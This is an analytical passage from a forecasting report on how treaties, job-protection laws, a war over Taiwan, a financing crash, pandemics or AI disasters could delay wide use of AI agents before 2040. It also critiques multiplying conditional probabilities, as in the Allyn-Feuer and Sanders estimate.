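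The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which governments ban almost all AI research for an unspecified period and progress becomes at least ten times slower. If agents were two years away from matching skilled workers when the ban began in 2029, they would not match them until about 2049. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that a ban could slow progress this much without intrusive surveillance, because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be hard to draw.

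Firms would still adopt whatever AI existed when the ban began, including worker-level agents if they had been developed by then. Semafor argues that current capabilities could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped today. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. But the agents of 2026 fail at much of what skilled workers do, so a strict and lasting ban that started now would probably rule out worker-level agents before 2040.

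### Laws that protect jobs

Governments could also delay wide use without slowing research. A law might require a person to approve an agent's decisions, restrict which tasks agents can do, or tax firms that replace staff with agents. Voters may care more about such laws than about a treaty on superintelligence, because the laws would respond to job losses people could see.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave a 30% chance that regulation of AI development or use would prevent AGI from transforming the economy by 2043, assuming the technology was otherwise on track. They expected people to feel unsafe in their jobs as thinking, talking machines became cheaper, and governments to respond to the resulting unrest and to the threat to national security.

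The LessWrong reviewer's median date for a large shock to the labour market is 2031, if governments do not regulate. The reviewer expects pressure in the US for limits on robots before then, and less pressure in China. National laws would therefore probably differ, and firms could move some computer-based work to countries that allowed agents to do it. A law in one large country would have to last for years and cover many occupations to keep agents out of wide use until 2040.

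### A war over Taiwan

A war could stop the supply of new AI chips, because TSMC makes the leading ones in Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that sanctions after a Chinese invasion could shut down most of the world's production even if no wider war followed. Building new advanced factories elsewhere would take four or five years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of lead times, and longer if the equipment makers were also short of parts.

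If no new chips were made for five years, data centres would keep running the ones they had, but total computing power would stop growing. On the slower path projected for chip production after 2028, it would otherwise grow 1.56x a year, or about ninefold over five years. Developers could still improve their algorithms, but they would have fewer chips for experiments, and customers would compete for a fixed supply of computing power. If worker-level agents already existed, the shortage would raise prices and slow their spread. If they didn't yet exist, it could easily delay their arrival by about five years.

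Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that wars would prevent AGI from transforming the economy by 2043. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 1.8% a year, or 21% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2039. But they expected the risk to rise as AGI got closer, because countries falling behind in AI would fear losing their military and economic power and so become more likely to start a war.

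The 21% estimate also applies to AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at the same cost as human workers. Worker-level agents should come earlier, so a war is less likely to start in time to stop them. The estimate is therefore probably too high for them, unless the danger of war over Taiwan has risen since 2023.

### A collapse in financing

OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, and lenders have funded much of the industry's construction. Rajan and Rajan (2026) ask how AI companies will pay the interest on their growing debts, and whether a financial crisis could follow. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel attribute the industry's high valuations and rapid construction to a bubble.

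If lenders withdrew, builders would start fewer data centres, but computing power would keep growing for a while because a very large data centre takes two to three years to plan and build. If builders finished the sites already under way, a crash in 2027 would mainly reduce the computing power added in 2029 or 2030. Two years without new financing would then mean roughly two years of little growth in computing power. The delay would be longer if investors lost confidence for a decade, or if AI revenue had stopped growing because agents were not improving.

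A crash would do less damage to deployment than to research. The chips would still work after their owners went bankrupt, and the new owners could rent them out more cheaply because they had paid less for them. Firms trying to cut costs in a recession might adopt agents sooner, although they would have less money to reorganise.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 5% chance that a depression would push AGI past 2043. They assumed that a severe depression happens once every 200 years, which makes one about 10% likely in 20 years, and that half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay. A collapse confined to AI financing is much more likely than such a depression but would be less harmful, so 5% may still be reasonable for a delay long enough to matter.

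### Pandemics and accidents

A severe pandemic could close offices and factories, disrupt supply chains and distract governments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance that pandemics would delay AGI past 2043. They thought AI would reduce the danger from natural diseases and increase the danger from engineered ones.

AI could also cause a disaster that halts its own development. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. The response might delay AI more than the event itself, because governments might then accept the kind of agreement they now reject. OpenAI's two-week pause after the attack on Hugging Face is a small example of such a response.

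Deliberate delays are hard to separate from shocks because one event can cause another. An accident may lead to a treaty, and a war may lead to a financial crash. A forecaster who adds up separate probabilities for all of them can count the same delay several times.

### Forecasts that leave delay out

The simplest way to deal with delay is to assume there will be none, as Todd and the AI Futures Project do to different degrees. This separates the technological question from the political one, so people who disagree about treaties can still compare their views on AI.

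Todd's forecast assumes no major pause but does not rule out a war or a crash, so the 30% he gives to everything outside his two main scenarios should already include some allowance for those shocks. Anyone who reduces his 70% for all possible delays will count them twice. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger assumption, so its dates need a larger correction.

LEAP's forecast needs no correction for interruptions, because its question about AGI did not tell panelists to assume uninterrupted development. Their rough 20% chance of AGI before 2040 therefore already includes pauses, wars and crashes. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which gave them a reason to think about obstacles. Not assuming uninterrupted development may explain part of the gap between LEAP's dates and those of the AI Futures Project,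 although LEAP's members also predicted slower progress than occurred on tests that no pause affected.

### Widening the distribution

Some forecasters allow for surprises by spreading their probability over more years. Brendan Halstead did this when he lowered the chance his model gave of an automated coder arriving by 2035.

When a forecast becomes wider, the effect on the chance of a date before 2040 depends on the forecast's median. This is true, for example, of a symmetrical bell curve whose standard deviation, a measure of its width, rises from three years to ten.

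| Median date | Chance before 2040, narrow curve | Chance before 2040, wide curve |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2033 | 99% | 76% |
| Start of 2045 | 5% | 31% |

Widening a forecast adds both earlier and later dates, so it lowers the chance of a date before 2040 if the median is earlier than that and raises it if the median is later. Widening is right for general uncertainty about the technology but wrong for a treaty or a war, which can delay agents but would seldom bring them sooner. Someone who expects agents in 2045 should not think a date before 2040 more likely because of the risk of war. To allow for delay alone, a forecaster has to move some probability from early dates to late ones and leave the rest where it is, as Halstead did.

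### Multiplying the risks

A forecaster can also list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks, at human cost or less, would be in large-scale use by 2043. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

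| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
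| Wars do not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not prevent it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The technical and economic steps account for most of the low result. The probabilities in the first five rows multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible delays reduce that to 0.4%. Someone who thinks the first five rows are far too pessimistic can still use the last five, which multiply to about 38%. Those figures imply a 62% chance that at least one of the five delays will push AGI past 2043.

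Several of the first five steps matter less for worker-level agents, which do not need robots. The 16% for running costs also looks too low for computer-based work. It rests on an estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and on doubts about how cheaply chips could match that. Claude Fable 5 cost up to $950 for each acceptable freelance project, or about $33 for each hour the project would take a person. The agent succeeded on only one project in six, so this does not show that AI can do a skilled person's work at that price. But lack of ability limited the agent more than the cost of computing did.

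### The objection to multiplying

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* "unreasonably conjunctive", meaning that it required too many separate successes. Progress on one step can make up for failure on another. If researchers find much better algorithms, AI needs fewer chips, so chip production does not also have to grow enormously. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That calculation gives one in 32, but the correct answer is one in two.

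Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already allowed for this, because each of their probabilities assumes success on the steps before it. They agreed in the same discussion that AI progress, running costs and the scale of manufacturing were "massively correlated". They gave the growth in chips and power a 46% chance, and would have given it much less without assuming the earlier successes.

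Their reply is mathematically correct. If every number is conditional on the earlier steps, the product is right however closely the steps are related. But such numbers are hard to produce. To estimate the tenth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world where nine unlikely things have already happened and judge how much it would differ from today's. Most people will not adjust enough, and a small error at each step becomes a large one in the product. For example, raising each of ten steps from 90% to 95% raises the product from 35% to 60%.

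The five possible delays show how much the connections between risks matter. Suppose the figure for each delay were an ordinary probability, estimated without taking the other steps into account.

| How the five risks are related | Chance of avoiding all of them |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 15% |
| They are independent | 38% |
| The smaller ones happen only when the largest does | 70% |

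The chance of avoiding all these risks is probably above 38%, because they tend to occur together. A war, for example, would make a depression, a treaty and emergency regulation all more likely. If the risks cluster in this way, there is a greater chance that none of them occurs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers, but say it is hard to get above 10%.

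Multiplying probabilities is still useful for a short list of clearly different risks. The forecaster has to estimate how likely a war is, for example, which an overall guess doesn't require. The result is more trustworthy with three broad risks than with ten narrow ones.

### What a 25% chance of a long delay does

Suppose there is a 25% chance that pauses, laws or shocks will delay the wide use of agents until after 2040. If the chance of wide use before 2040 would otherwise be *P*, it becomes

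*P* × (1 − 0.25).

In Todd's scenarios with deployment lags of four and ten years, a 70% chance falls to about 52% and a 40% chance falls to 30%.

| Chance of a delay past 2040 | Starting from 70% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 36% |
| 25% | about 52% | 30% |
| 40% | 42% | 24% |
| 62%, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 26% | 15% |

The last row is too pessimistic for a forecast to the end of 2039, because its risks cover 20 years from 2023. If the risks are constant over time, the chance of at least one derailment in the 13 years to the end of 2039 is about 47%, which would reduce 70% to 37%. Even 37% is probably too pessimistic, because it includes shocks that Todd's figures should already partly allow for.

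The 25% is an assumption. Someone might reach it by giving a 10% chance to a treaty or law strict enough to keep agents out of wide use, 10% to a war with the same effect, and 7% to everything else. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.93, or about 25%. The chance of any pause at all is much higher, and two large AI companies have already paused some of their work. Plan A would not count toward the 25%, because agents are in wide use well before 2040 in that scenario.

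The chance that a delay pushes wide use past 2039 also depends on when capable agents arrive, which a single percentage ignores. With a four-year lag, agents that become capable by the end of 2029 would be in wide use by the end of 2033, and only a further delay of more than six years would push that past 2039. A shorter delay would be enough for agents in Todd's slower scenario, which arrive between 2030 and 2035. Suppose the chance of a long enough delay is 10% in the fast scenario and 40% in the slower one. The overall chance of wide use before 2040 is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 54%, close to the simpler estimate of 52%.

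The 40% figure is much more sensitive to delays, even short ones, because with a ten-year lag agents must be capable by the end of 2029. A two-year slowdown, the most that Amodei has suggested, would reduce the figure to about 15%, even without a war, crash or treaty.
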